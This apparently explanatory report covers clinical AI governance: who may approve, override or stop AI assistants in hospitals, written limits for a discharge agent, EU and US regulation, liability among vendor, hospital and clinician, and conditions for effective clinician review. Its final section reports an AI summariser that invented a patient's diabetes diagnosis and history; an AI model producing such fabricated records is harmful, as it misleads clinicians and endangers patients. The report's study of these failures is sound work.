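### Acting on an output and overruling it

The woman whose kidneys failed overnight got another injection because nobody on duty thought they were entitled to act on a correct recommendation. In *The ‘Wild West’ of Medicine*, a British radiologist describes the opposite problem (Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson, 2025). AI software had reported bleeding in a patient's brain. A radiologist reviewed the scan and found none, but the treating physician, who could also see the AI result, insisted that the radiologist call a specialist at another centre in the middle of the night to confirm that there was no bleed.

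The physician may have had good reason to want a second opinion, but the hospital had shown the AI result to two doctors without deciding whose reading would stand if they disagreed. A short rule would have been enough, such as "The radiologist's report stands unless a second radiologist at the same hospital changes it."

Ganesh and colleagues interviewed 22 people in the US and Britain, mostly radiologists and medical physicists, between March 2024 and March 2025. Almost all thought the clinician who uses an AI device bears final responsibility for what happens to the patient. The American Medical Association likewise holds that clinical decisions must stay with clinicians.

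The interviewees disagreed on who should check that a device keeps working. Some named the individual department, others a national body or an independent third party. An American radiologist trusted vendors to report their own performance because the hospital lacked the resources to check it. A British scientist saw little point in planning the monitoring "until someone agrees whose responsibility it is".

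This can leave a clinician answerable for software whose performance they can't check. Ganesh and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control. Whatever the law on liability, a hospital that holds the clinician responsible still has to decide who should check the error rates each month. Most of the interviewees had some experience of AI governance, and all but one of the Americans worked at academic centres, so hospitals with fewer specialists may well be less organised.

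A right to override is also useless if the software acts before anyone can exercise it. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which concerns autonomous diagnostic agents in sub-Saharan Africa, proposes that hospitals test before buying whether a patient or clinician can stop the output from taking clinical effect until a human has reviewed it. If they can't, the deployment fails the test, however accurate the agent is. The timing matters because ward staff can't add a pause to a product that doesn't support one.

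### Stopping one output and stopping the tool

The ward's ordinary escalation process can deal with a doubtful dose for one patient, even if an assistant drafted the order. Shutting the assistant down across the hospital is a different decision from rejecting one dose, because it affects every ward that uses the tool.

It helps if several people have the authority to stop an AI tool. A needless pause usually means a few hours of manual work, while a delay in finding the one authorized manager could seriously harm a patient. A hospital might therefore let any senior clinician on duty pause a tool, but leave the decision to restart it to one person who knows why it was paused.

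Turning off an AI tool may make a ward less safe if staff have come to depend on it and forgotten how to work without it. Before launch, the hospital therefore needs a substitute procedure as well as a kill switch. Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that leaders at Parkview Health and elsewhere now design the switch in advance.

Without an agreed procedure for stopping an AI system, staff may decide for themselves when to turn it off. A British radiologist told Ganesh and colleagues that some practitioners had turned off a stroke-detection system after the hospital introduced it without involving them. They may have had sound objections, but colleagues who assumed the system was still checking scans would have been wrong.

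Shutting a tool down is also the most drastic of several options. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists milder ones, such as recalibrating the model, redesigning its alerts or narrowing its permitted use, and calls for a written record of the reasons for each decision. Someone who can only leave the tool on or turn it off will probably hesitate to act on an early sign of trouble.

### Two owners and a separate team

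*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) describes a way to assign these rights for every tool. The white paper, which the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy published in March, draws on a workshop and conversations with health systems.

Each tool has a deployment team with two owners. The clinical owner, whom the paper also calls the business owner or champion, knows the work the tool affects, and the technology owner knows the tool. A hospital that buys its software still needs its own technology owner, and some appoint a member of the IT staff.

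A separate governance team oversees the deployment, if possible with no members in common. The separation is useful because people who have championed a tool are badly placed to notice that it is failing. Before launch, the work passes between the teams as follows:

1. The deployment team defines the tool's purpose, rates its known risks by severity and likelihood, and supplies test results.
2. It proposes safeguards, a monitoring plan with safety thresholds, and a plan for pausing the tool and working without it.
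3. It names the people who will carry out the safeguards, read the monitoring results and manage updates, and the person accountable for final safety decisions.
4. The governance team questions the plan, may ask for changes, and reports to the body that governs AI across the whole organisation.

In the dosing case, the third step would have revealed that the doctor and the pharmacist were each leaving the check to the other, because the plan would have needed a name beside that check. It would not have stopped the nurse who bypassed the pharmacy.

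Joyce and colleagues also want a central, searchable inventory that records each tool's purpose, users, conditions of use and accountable person. Maintaining one is a big job. TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* reports that Inova Health in Virginia uses about 70 AI features, adds 12 or more a month, and used to track them in spreadsheets.

An escalation path takes serious events to the governance body and, if necessary, to senior leadership. At Duke Health, when a safety report has an AI flag, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the ordinary investigation and work alongside the tool's two owners. The owners know the most about the tool but have an interest in the finding, so it helps that others take part.

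The white paper lets each hospital choose who has final authority, and it does not compare event rates between hospitals with and without this structure. Economou also works for the Duke Health programme that the paper presents as an example. The design is sensible, but a small hospital may struggle to staff two teams with different people.

### Seven decisions before launch

*The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* (2026) traces failed adoption to seven decisions that hospitals leave implicit before deployment. Three concern authority: who holds which decision rights, how problems escalate, and what authority the tool's output carries. The other four cover where the tool sits in the workflow, who answers for the results, how people correct errors, and whether anyone can see what would have happened without the tool.

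The paper argues that staff develop workarounds if the hospital doesn't make these decisions. They acknowledge alerts just to dismiss them, write their notes around the output and avoid its recommendations. The usage figures may still look good.

The evidence is a new classification of 12 published deployments. One is the second version of Epic's sepsis model, which ranked patients by risk well, scoring between 0.82 and 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But only 13% to 26% of its positive results were correct, and staff had to handle many alerts.

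This case fits the argument only loosely, because a doctor who dismisses alerts that are wrong about three-quarters of the time or more may simply be responding to a poor tool. Authority still matters, since someone has to be entitled to set the alert threshold. A higher threshold would usually mean fewer false alarms but more missed cases. The same people devised the seven categories and sorted the 12 cases into them, so a good fit is weak evidence about causes. The categories are more convincing as a set of questions to ask before buying a tool.

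### Written limits for a discharge agent

An assistant that acts needs written limits on its authority. *AI governance has to follow the work* (Josephson, 2026) shows that a phrase such as "automating intake" is too vague, because it could cover anything from reading a referral to updating the patient's record.

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, specify the limits for a system that prepares patients to leave hospital. An orchestrator coordinates three agents. One compares drug lists, another deals with insurers and appointments, and the third drafts the patient's instructions.

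| Limit | Entry for the discharge system |
|---|---|
| May do alone | Read the chart, compare drug lists, retrieve appointments |
| May only propose | Flag a discrepancy and draft discharge instructions for a clinician |
| May never do | Sign a discharge order, send instructions to the patient, change a standing drug order |
| Must escalate | Conflicts that remain after a set number of attempts |
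| Must hand over | The case and its context, to the on-call clinician, once a time limit has passed |
| Must stop | When chart data has been missing for two hours, the system is unavailable or a clinician overrides it |

Suppose the woman with the clot is ready to go home on one injection a day. The medication agent reads her records without asking anyone and finds that the pharmacy's list still shows two. It flags the difference, and the orchestrator includes it in the draft for the clinician. The clinician decides which dose is right, corrects the record and signs. If her kidney result is missing from the chart, the system must stop after two hours. If the system runs past its time limit, the on-call clinician receives the case with everything the agents have gathered.

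The top row gives the software more authority than it seems to, because an agent allowed to compare two lists on its own is also allowed to conclude that they match. If it overlooks the second injection, it raises no flag, and the clinician sees no discrepancy to resolve in the draft. A hospital could have a pharmacist check a sample of the cases in which the agent found no discrepancy.

Two other entries need more work before a ward could use them. Arora and colleagues leave the number of attempts blank, and elsewhere they require the software to send conflicts between the medication and insurance agents to a clinician without resolving them. The hospital would have to decide what an attempt may include, since fetching a newer drug list seems harmless but choosing between two doses does not. Handing a case to the on-call clinician achieves little if that clinician, like the night doctor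 in the earlier case, doesn't feel entitled to act.

The safest way to prevent the system from taking prohibited actions is to give it no technical means of signing or sending anything. Arora and colleagues also require new tests of every boundary and escalation trigger after a model upgrade, with clinical sign-off. Even a more accurate model needs these tests, because it could still send instructions that it is only allowed to draft.

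Under their scheme, the team first decides whether to use an agent at all, and has to commit in advance to a measurable advantage. The discharge system has to reduce both delays and drug-list errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes, compared with a clinical audit. This commitment makes it harder to keep a disappointing tool, but 90 episodes are too few to reliably distinguish a real improvement from chance. If 30% of discharges normally contain an error, the hospital would expect 27 in 90, and 21 or fewer would meet the target. An agent that changed nothing would meet the error target by chance about one time in ten.

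Arora and colleagues developed the scheme with advice from two experienced practitioners and have yet to test it on a working system.

### When an owner leaves

Every structure of this kind depends on named people, and the list goes out of date when they leave or change roles. Joyce and colleagues tell hospitals to reassign accountability when people change jobs, but this works only if someone notices the change. Ganesh and colleagues found that medical students and residents were doing some of the AI governance work in radiology, often as volunteers. Those trainees would leave when their training ended.

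*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) reports a simulation of three invented hospitals over six months. The largest has 800 beds and grows from 22 agents to about 40. Each month, every agent has a 5% chance of losing its owner and continuing to run without one. Prakash and colleagues assumed this rate rather than measuring it.

If each agent has a 5% chance of losing its owner in any month, a hospital with 40 agents would lose two owners a month on average. A single agent would have a 46% chance of losing its owner at least once in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). The true monthly rate may be much lower. At 1%, the yearly chance would be 11%, and the hospital would lose an owner about every two and a half months, which is still often enough to need a routine for replacing them.

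In practice, agents would also lose their owners in clusters. If an informatics nurse who owns ten agents resigns, all ten lose their owner on the same day.

Prakash and colleagues simulated four arrangements: no governance, an inventory alone, a general risk-management framework, and a five-layer scheme of their own. After six months, 6.4% of agents in the medium-sized hospital had no owner under the five-layer scheme, compared with 12.4% under the general framework. They conclude that an inventory alone is insufficient. That may be true, but the simulation can't establish it, because they chose in advance how well each arrangement would detect each problem and gave their own scheme the best overall rates.

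Their practical suggestions don't depend on these results. A hospital can count the agents that run without an active owner or approval, and measure how long it takes to withdraw an agent's access after retiring it. It can also give every agent an expiry date, so that agents whose owners have left eventually stop. The hospital would need to send warnings first and have a substitute procedure ready, since an agent that expires during a night shift could itself cause an incident.

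Hospitals are not used to retiring software. "We’re really good at addition, we’re really bad at subtraction," the chief data officer of Montefiore Health System in New York says in *The AI investment strategy for health systems* (Becker's Hospital Review).

### Testing the rules with invented cases

An appointed owner may still not know how to decide. A hospital could check for this before an event occurs by copying the method that Poudyal (2026) developed in *Stress-testing university AI governance*, using the policies of five universities in Western Australia.

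Poudyal collected a fixed set of 133 public documents and wrote 15 scenarios in five families. In each family, the AI first helps a person, then carries out a delegated task, and finally acts on standing authority. In one family, for example, the AI privately assists a student in lectures, then attends in the student's place, then represents the student in an appeal.

Poudyal examined 15 scenarios at each of five universities, or 75 cases in all. Poudyal scored each case from 0 to 3 on six criteria: whether the documents recognised the situation, gave somebody authority to decide it, were consistent with one another, set out usable steps, protected the rights at stake, and provided for their own revision. Poudyal did not average the scores, because clear principles can't make up for the absence of anyone entitled to apply them.

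| What the AI does | A rule settles the case | A named authority decides by stated criteria | No complete route to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assists a person | 2 | 14 | 9 |
| Carries out a delegated task | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| Acts on standing authority | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Fifty cases had an authority gap. In all of them, the documents named a role, such as a committee or an office, but the role lacked the criteria or the process for making the decision. Poudyal found no other outright failure in 30 of the 50. Adding a page of criteria and a route for review might have closed many of these gaps, though appointing another officer would not have closed any.

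The figures don't generalize to hospitals. Poudyal wrote the scenarios and scored them alone, and public documents may omit procedures that staff know well. The scoring is also strict: one missing element can leave a case without a complete route, even if sensible people would have coped. Some of the fall from 16 governed cases to none reflects how futuristic the last scenarios are.

A hospital could avoid several of these weaknesses by testing its internal procedures and having two people score each case separately. In one set of scenarios, an assistant might suggest an enoxaparin dose, then queue the order, then change an active order when a new kidney result arrives. For each scenario, the testers would look up who may approve the use, override the output and stop the tool. They could then phone those people at 2 a.m. to ask whether they know they have this authority.

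### The cost of another approval

Each new approval can also add a delay. Nabile Safdar, the chief AI officer of Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, warns in Becker's Hospital Review's *Emory’s AI chief ready for agents* that a single committee can become "a choke point". Delay can harm patients if the tool works. In the Swedish trial's early results, AI-supported reading found about one more cancer per 1,000 women than standard reading. At that rate, a programme that screens 5,000 women a month would find about five fewer cancers at screening for each month it spent on approval.

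Delay can also push staff towards tools that nobody has approved. In a Wolters Kluwer survey, about 40% of health workers had come across unapproved AI tools at work and nearly 17% had used them, according to TechTarget's *Managing shadow AI risks as healthcare embraces innovation*. An American radiation oncologist told Ganesh and colleagues that their committee seldom rejects anything, partly out of concern that people would find a way around it.

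Tian and colleagues argue that a hospital can't work out all its governance in advance, because many disputes over responsibility appear only when people use the tool. They also argue that pilots often end before the hospital has had time to learn from these disputes.

These are good reasons not to send every tool through one slow queue, and several hospitals have found ways to avoid that. Bryan Health in Nebraska first sorts proposals to see which need a full review by its five specialist groups, as Joyce and colleagues describe. Emory lets clinical specialties make most decisions and escalates riskier uses, such as agents or tools that deal with patients autonomously. Intermountain Health aims to approve or reject an idea within 30 days, according to the AHA account.

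Cutting people out of the decision doesn't reliably save time. Montefiore first set up a small body to decide quickly, but it got stuck when clinical and financial staff reached different conclusions. The second version had them all meet together. Even the Hebei hospital, whose experience is the best argument for learning by doing, gave a dedicated AI laboratory a formal mandate before extending the tools to wider clinical use.

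Every AI tool needs monitoring and an owner for as long as it runs, even if it was approved quickly. South Shore Health, a single-hospital system in Massachusetts, set up its governance so that it could reject tools as often as it approved them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why some CIOs are reining in AI*. The system's chief information officer warns that a hospital with so few staff can't sustain unchecked adoption.

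Most of this evidence comes from executives describing their own organisations, and Intermountain's 30 days is a target rather than a measured decision time. CommonSpirit's figures are a little more informative. Its committee has refused 17 uses, and the system has 260 active AI tools, so the committee is clearly not blocking everything, but these counts don't measure how long the approved tools had to wait.

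## Dividing responsibility among vendor, hospital and clinician

A hospital can decide who may approve, override or stop an AI assistant, but that decision binds only its staff. The vendor has separate duties, and if a patient sues, a court will decide for itself who was at fault. People who argue about who is responsible often disagree less than they think, because they mean different things by the word.

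*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 22 studies, most from American settings, along with US law and official guidance, and distinguishes four dimensions of accountability. The last column below applies each dimension to the version of the dosing case where the hospital approved the assistant for dosing but nobody compared its suggestions with the kidney results.

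| Dimension | What it covers | In the dosing case |
|---|---|---|
| Legal liability | Exposure to lawsuits and regulators after harm | Falls on whoever a court finds at fault, or whoever settles |
| Clinical responsibility | The treating clinicians' duty to review the output and act on it | The doctor signed without looking at the kidney result |
| Institutional governance | The hospital's duties in buying, monitoring and overseeing the tool | The hospital required a check and assigned it to nobody |
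| Vendor obligations | The developer's duties on accuracy, updates and transparency | The assistant ignored a result that was in the chart |

Clinicians, hospitals and vendors each have duties before anything goes wrong, but legal liability afterwards may fall on someone other than the party that failed in its duty. In an English NHS hospital, for example, the trust normally pays the damages when an employed doctor is negligent, while the doctor answers to the medical regulator.

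The review gives several examples of responsibility that nobody assigned. In one study, AI moved scans with a suspected pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs) up the radiologists' worklist. The time to detection fell from 7,714 minutes, more than five days, to 87 minutes, and the share of missed cases fell from 44.8% to 2.6%. The radiologists were responsible for the diagnoses, but it remained unclear who was responsible for 12 missed diagnoses. In a randomised trial of a sepsis algorithm, hospital deaths fell from 21.3% to 9.0%, but the researchers did not specify who would be responsible for harm to a patient. Both tools seem to have worked well, so good performance evidently doesn't settle who is responsible.

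These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because a paper about how quickly a tool finds clots has little reason to include who would pay for a missed one, and the hospital may have settled that by contract. Still, the situation is common. About 79% of American hospitals use predictive models made by their electronic records vendor, and Conteh and colleagues found no framework for dividing accountability for these models among hospital, developer, vendor and clinician.

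### Article 26 and the hospital's duties in Europe

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives separate duties to the provider that develops a high-risk AI system and the deployer that uses it. A hospital is a deployer, and its main duties are in Article 26. *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a blog post by the IT company Cognizant, summarises them. The hospital must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. It must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider and the relevant authorities.

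Authority is the hardest part of the requirement to meet. The pharmacist in the dosing case was competent to oversee the assistant, but a hospital that named this pharmacist as the overseer without deciding whether the pharmacy could hold an order would not have met the requirement. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short. Patients often sue later than that, and the log may be the only record of what the assistant suggested.

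Article 26 applies only to high-risk AI. This includes AI in a medical device if the device rules require an outside body to assess it, and software that triages emergency patients, which the Act lists separately. A scribe that only drafts notes would usually fall outside both groups, although hospitals use this kind of assistant most.

Article 26 also does not yet bind a hospital that uses an AI medical device. The Act as passed applies these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027 and to AI in emergency triage from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to August 2028 and December 2027 respectively, at the latest.

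The Act also doesn't settle who pays for an injury. *AI liability*, an opinion piece in Becker's Hospital Review, cites a November 2025 World Health Organization survey in which only four countries in the organization's European region had liability standards for AI errors.

### Who regulates the assistant in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. By the end of 2025, it had authorised more than 1,450 devices that use AI. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a device. Among other conditions, excluded software must not analyse medical images and must let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

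Software that reads mammograms is a medical device, while a scribe that only drafts notes usually isn't. A dosing assistant could be either. It has a stronger case for exemption from device regulation if it displays the patient's weight, the kidney result and the guideline behind its suggestion than if it displays only "80 mg twice a day".

The exemption relies on the clinician to do some of the checking the FDA would otherwise do, which is reasonable when the clinician can see everything that matters. But the American Medical Association (AMA) warns in Bettelheim (2026), *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, that an assistant may make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and that the physician may be unable to verify what went into it. Hospitals used an early version of Epic's sepsis model as decision support with no FDA clearance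 and only their own governance to control it. In an external study, it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, according to Cognizant.

Other federal authorities cover other parts of the work, and they place their demands on different parties.

| Authority | What it covers | Who mainly has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Safety and effectiveness of software that is a medical device | The manufacturer |
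| ONC, the federal office for health information technology | Transparency about predictive decision support in certified record systems | The developer of the record system |
| CMS, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid | Conditions for taking part in the programmes, quality reporting and payment | The hospital |
| HIPAA, the health privacy law | Privacy and security of patient data | The hospital, and vendors that handle data for it |
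| Federal Trade Commission | Deceptive or unfair claims and data practices | The vendor |

No single body follows an assistant from approval to retirement. Conteh and colleagues argue that splitting authority among several agencies makes it less likely that any of them will notice and correct a tool's declining performance. Hospitals are left to do much of the monitoring, but only 58.1% of those in a national sample monitored their models after implementation in 2024.

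Legislatures in 30 states passed 115 AI-related measures in 2026, and governors had signed 108 of them by mid-October, according to a count by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy organisation, cited in KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026). Most of the health measures address narrow problems. Eight states limited insurers' ability to deny or reduce coverage based on an AI system's output alone, and at least five restricted AI in mental health care.

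A new California law requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI tools. This makes the hospital responsible for protecting the doctor's freedom to disagree with the tool. How much the law achieves will depend on what counts as keeping that freedom. For example, a doctor who may reject any suggestion but must justify each rejection in writing has only limited independence.

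Congress has not settled how to divide responsibility either. On 29 October 2026 Senator Bill Cassidy released a discussion draft of the PATIENT AI Act, which would streamline oversight of AI health technologies and create financial incentives to adopt them. In its letter *The PATIENT AI Act Needs a Patient Rights Framework* (2026), the advocacy group Stand for Health Freedom asks for a right to decline autonomous AI services and for access to care from a human instead.

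### The American Medical Association's proposal

On 13 October 2026 the American Medical Association released a nonbinding framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that it would assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent or reduce harm.

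An issue brief on liability followed on 29 October. As reported in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), it assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and healthcare organisations. According to the brief, physicians can't be expected to protect patients from harm by clinical AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control.

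Under the October rule, different parties could be responsible for the same wrong dose of enoxaparin. If the vendor knew that its model tended to ignore kidney results and didn't disclose this, the vendor would bear most of the accountability. If the vendor disclosed the fault and the hospital switched the assistant on without assigning anyone to check, the hospital would bear most of it. If the screen showed the kidney result beside the dose, with a warning, and the doctor signed without reading either, it would be hard to blame anyone but the doctor.

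In real cases, the four criteria can assign responsibility to different parties. The vendor usually knows most about the model's faults, the hospital has authority over how staff use it, and the doctor has one of the last chances to prevent the injury. The rule doesn't establish which criterion should count most.

Becker's Hospital Review sets out a more detailed division, which is the author's and not the AMA's. Developers would be responsible for design, data, performance claims, known limitations and disclosure of updates. Health systems would be responsible for careful purchasing, local testing, workflow and training. Clinicians would be responsible for using the tool appropriately, checking its output more closely when the risk is higher, and documenting when they rely on it or override it. Under this scheme, a vendor that changed its model without telling the hospital would fail in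 its duty even if the new version were better.

On 9 November the American Medical Association's House of Delegates adopted a policy of seeking federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. The association also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. It argues that hospitals, insurers and vendors should be responsible when they require physicians to use a particular product and that product causes a harmful error.

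This protection would depend heavily on what "as intended" means. A doctor who asked a note-drafting tool for a dose would presumably not be protected. The clinicians at Veterans Affairs could hardly have shown that they were using their chat tools as intended, because the department had never defined the tools' clinical uses. The protection would therefore be weakest for doctors whose hospital had not written a proper role definition.

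The word "required" is also ambiguous. Suppose a hospital lets its doctors choose whether to use an ambient scribe, then shortens appointments by five minutes because the scribe saves time. Nobody has ordered the doctors to use it, but most would struggle to finish their notes without it.

The policy would also protect physicians from liability for choosing not to use an AI tool or for declining its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. A law could do this narrowly by providing that disagreement with an AI is not in itself evidence of negligence. That seems right, since doctors need to be able to reject bad advice. A broader law could also shield a doctor who dismissed a correct warning about failing kidneys without reading it, and it is hard to see how that would benefit patients.

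The AMA still wants physicians to make the decisions. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* reports that the AMA's framework with the Digital Medicine Society keeps physicians ultimately responsible for decisions that reflect the patient's goals. This is consistent if clinical responsibility and legal liability are separate, though critics may reasonably point out that the AMA would keep authority with physicians while shifting much of the liability to others.

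### Contracts, and what vendors and hospitals want

A contract can move the cost of an error to a party that had no way to prevent it. The AMA's issue brief criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). In these clauses, one party promises to cover another's losses, so a hospital that indemnifies its vendor may have to pay for the vendor's mistakes.

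Suppose a hospital pays $200,000 a year for the dosing assistant, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. The bleeding leads to a settlement of $1 million, and all parties agree that the software was half to blame. The vendor's share would be $500,000, but the hospital can recover only $200,000 of it. If the hospital has also agreed to indemnify the vendor in full, it pays the whole $1 million.

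Software vendors are excluding their AI features from the usual warranties. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Broke the Software Contract*, which is not specific to healthcare, describes terms under which the vendor supplies the output "as is", doesn't guarantee its accuracy and makes the customer responsible for validating it. Vendors have some justification, because a language model can give different answers to the same question and the vendor can't control what a customer does with them. But a hospital buys a dosing assistant to get accurate doses, and the vendor has less reason to improve accuracy if the contract doesn't guarantee it.

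Licence terms can affect liability in court. Bettelheim reports that in an Alabama case about a death after heart screening, the software's developer was not held liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Almost any vendor could add such a term, so a general rule of this kind would leave vendors with very little liability. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, sees courts moving the other way, towards holding companies responsible for the actions of AI systems they design, train and deploy.

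Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, arguing that many are "black boxes" whose flaws are hard to identify. This argument is only partly convincing. A hospital doesn't need to see inside a model to count how often the doses it recommends are wrong, and only the hospital can find out whether its pharmacists are checking them. The vendor is better placed to notice a fault that appears once a month in each of 200 hospitals, because no single hospital would see enough cases.

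AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, is asking the FDA to keep its current approach to devices that use generative AI and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Matching monitoring to risk is sensible in principle. But because hospitals expect vendors to do the monitoring, a medium-risk assistant could go unmonitored if its vendor isn't required to do it.

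### Whether the clinician should absorb the liability

Many doctors fear that they will be blamed for errors they could not have prevented. Medical Protection, a British non-profit organisation that supports doctors facing claims, describes two legal risks in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026). A clinician who rejects an AI recommendation that turns out to be appropriate may be accused of negligence. One who follows a bad recommendation may become the "liability sink", the legal counterpart of the moral crumple zone, and be the obvious target for a claim despite having little control over the system.

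The best argument against placing liability on the doctor is that liability makes people more careful only about things they can control. A doctor can check a dose against a kidney test result, but can't retrain the model, stop a vendor's update or hire another pharmacist. If the doctor is held liable for all of these, the organisations that could fix them have less reason to do so. A 2025 brief in JAMA Health Forum also warned that expecting physicians to rely on opaque tools while holding them fully accountable could lead to burnout and further errors, according to Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?*.

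The bind Medical Protection describes is a little less severe in law than it appears. Negligence depends on whether the doctor took reasonable care, so a doctor who rejected a recommendation for a good reason has a defence even if the recommendation was right. Being accused is still expensive and frightening, so a busy doctor may find it safer to follow the AI.

English law makes the clinician or the trust easier to hold liable than the developer. Under product liability law, an injured person has to prove that a defective product caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. English courts have held that software is not a product for this purpose. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of legal experts, thinks the law would cover AI inside a physical product. By that reasoning, it would probably cover a dosing model inside an infusion pump but not the same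 model in a web browser. The EU has closed this gap with a directive that treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

The opposing argument is that patients are safer when one professional answers for the decision. When many people share responsibility, each can leave the check to another, as happened in the dosing case. A doctor who knows no one else will take the blame has a strong reason to look at the kidney result. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors, has heavily emphasized the physician's responsibility. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA objected in Law360 that the Federation's principles would make the physician solely liable, and argued that responsibility should go to whoever is best placed to reduce the harm. Glenn Cohen, a professor of health law at Harvard, was surprised by the emphasis on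 physicians and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or implement AI badly.

KFF reports that recent polling suggests more adults are open to health uses of AI if a human does the final review. That preference is little evidence of who people think should pay when the review fails.

Patients may find it harder to sue somebody other than the doctor. Cohen, who co-wrote a report from a 2024 summit held by the medical journal JAMA, lists the obstacles in Health Tech World's *AI could bring healthcare liability challenges, experts warn*. The patient may have little access to information about how the system works, may be unable to suggest a reasonable alternative design, and has to prove that the AI caused the injury. The vendor, the hospital and the doctor may blame one another. A law that protected the doctor and changed nothing else could leave some patients with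 no practical way to get compensation.

This is a serious objection to shielding doctors from liability and doing nothing else, but it doesn't justify making them liable for everything. The argument for a single accountable professional is about clinical responsibility, and it is convincing for the things a clinician can check. It is much weaker for an unannounced model update or a safety check that the hospital never staffed. A doctor who fears being blamed for those may become more anxious but has no way to be more careful about them.

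One way to protect both is to let the patient claim against the hospital, which lawyers call enterprise liability, and then let the hospital recover a share from the vendor if the software was at fault. The patient would not have to work out which party made the mistake, and the hospital would have a financial reason to assign its checks and choose its tools carefully. The hospital would also have to negotiate much better contracts, since a cap of one year's fees would still leave it $300,000 short in the example above.

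## Making clinician review effective

Most hospitals rely on a clinician to catch errors by checking the assistant's output before it takes effect. That safeguard was in place for the woman with the blood clot, but a doctor still signed the wrong dose.

To catch such a mistake, a reviewer needs enough time, the source material, the competence to judge the output, the authority to reject it, and no penalty for rejecting it. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary with a similar list, which also includes the practical ability to intervene. Most hospitals provide some of these conditions, but a review can fail if any one is missing.

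### What a reviewer needs

Time is the hardest condition to protect, because hospitals buy assistants to save it. Suppose an AI scribe saves a doctor four minutes on each of 20 notes a day, and checking each one carefully takes two. The doctor gains 40 minutes a day instead of 80. If the hospital has already filled all 80 with extra appointments, the doctor will have to skim the drafts. Skimming will also usually seem safe. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* (Preston, Habli and colleagues, 2026) warns that review may become cursory as clinicians get used to drafts that are good enough.

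The reviewer also needs something to compare the draft with. A doctor who checks a morning's notes at six in the evening compares them with memories of several similar conversations. A colleague who reads the note a week later wasn't in the room and has no memory to compare it with. This matters most for omissions, since nothing on the page shows that an allergy is missing. A transcript beside the draft would help if the doctor has time to read it.

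Competence includes knowing how the tool tends to fail. A doctor may know enoxaparin well but not know that the assistant sometimes ignores kidney results, and so may check the arithmetic but miss an incorrect dosing interval. For the pharmacist who let the wrong dose pass, the missing condition was authority.

Even a little extra effort can discourage people from rejecting AI advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. Clinicians may well be more conscientious, since treating patients is much more serious than labelling data. But many hospitals could easily create the same incentive by letting doctors accept a suggestion with one click but requiring a typed explanation to reject it. Separately, a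 doctor may worry that rejecting the advice counts as a breach of protocol.

### The false diabetes diagnosis

In 2025 a healthy London man in his mid-twenties, who had never had diabetes, received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis and went through his record with him. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, Fortune, 2025) reports that the diagnosis came from a summary labelled "generated by Annie AI". Annie is a tool from Anima Health that summarises incoming documents for general practices and suggests codes for the patient's record.

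The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis around that time, but the summary omitted this. Instead it listed chest pain and breathlessness from "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", type 2 diabetes diagnosed late the previous year, and several drugs with their doses. The document supposedly came from "Health Hospital", at 456 Care Road in Health City.

Dr Matthew Noble, a representative of the NHS, told Fortune that the practice made limited use of supervised AI and that this was a "one-off case of human error". He said a medical summariser (who condenses documents for the record) had spotted the mistake and was working on a corrected version, but was distracted and accidentally saved the original. Noble also said that the tool only suggests codes and a summary, and that a human must review each document before anyone files it or acts on it. Anima did not respond to Nolan's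 questions.

Annie invented a patient history when summarising documents, which was the job the practice used it for, and somebody then saved the wrong version. "Human error" accurately describes the second mistake, but the incident was also a capability failure.

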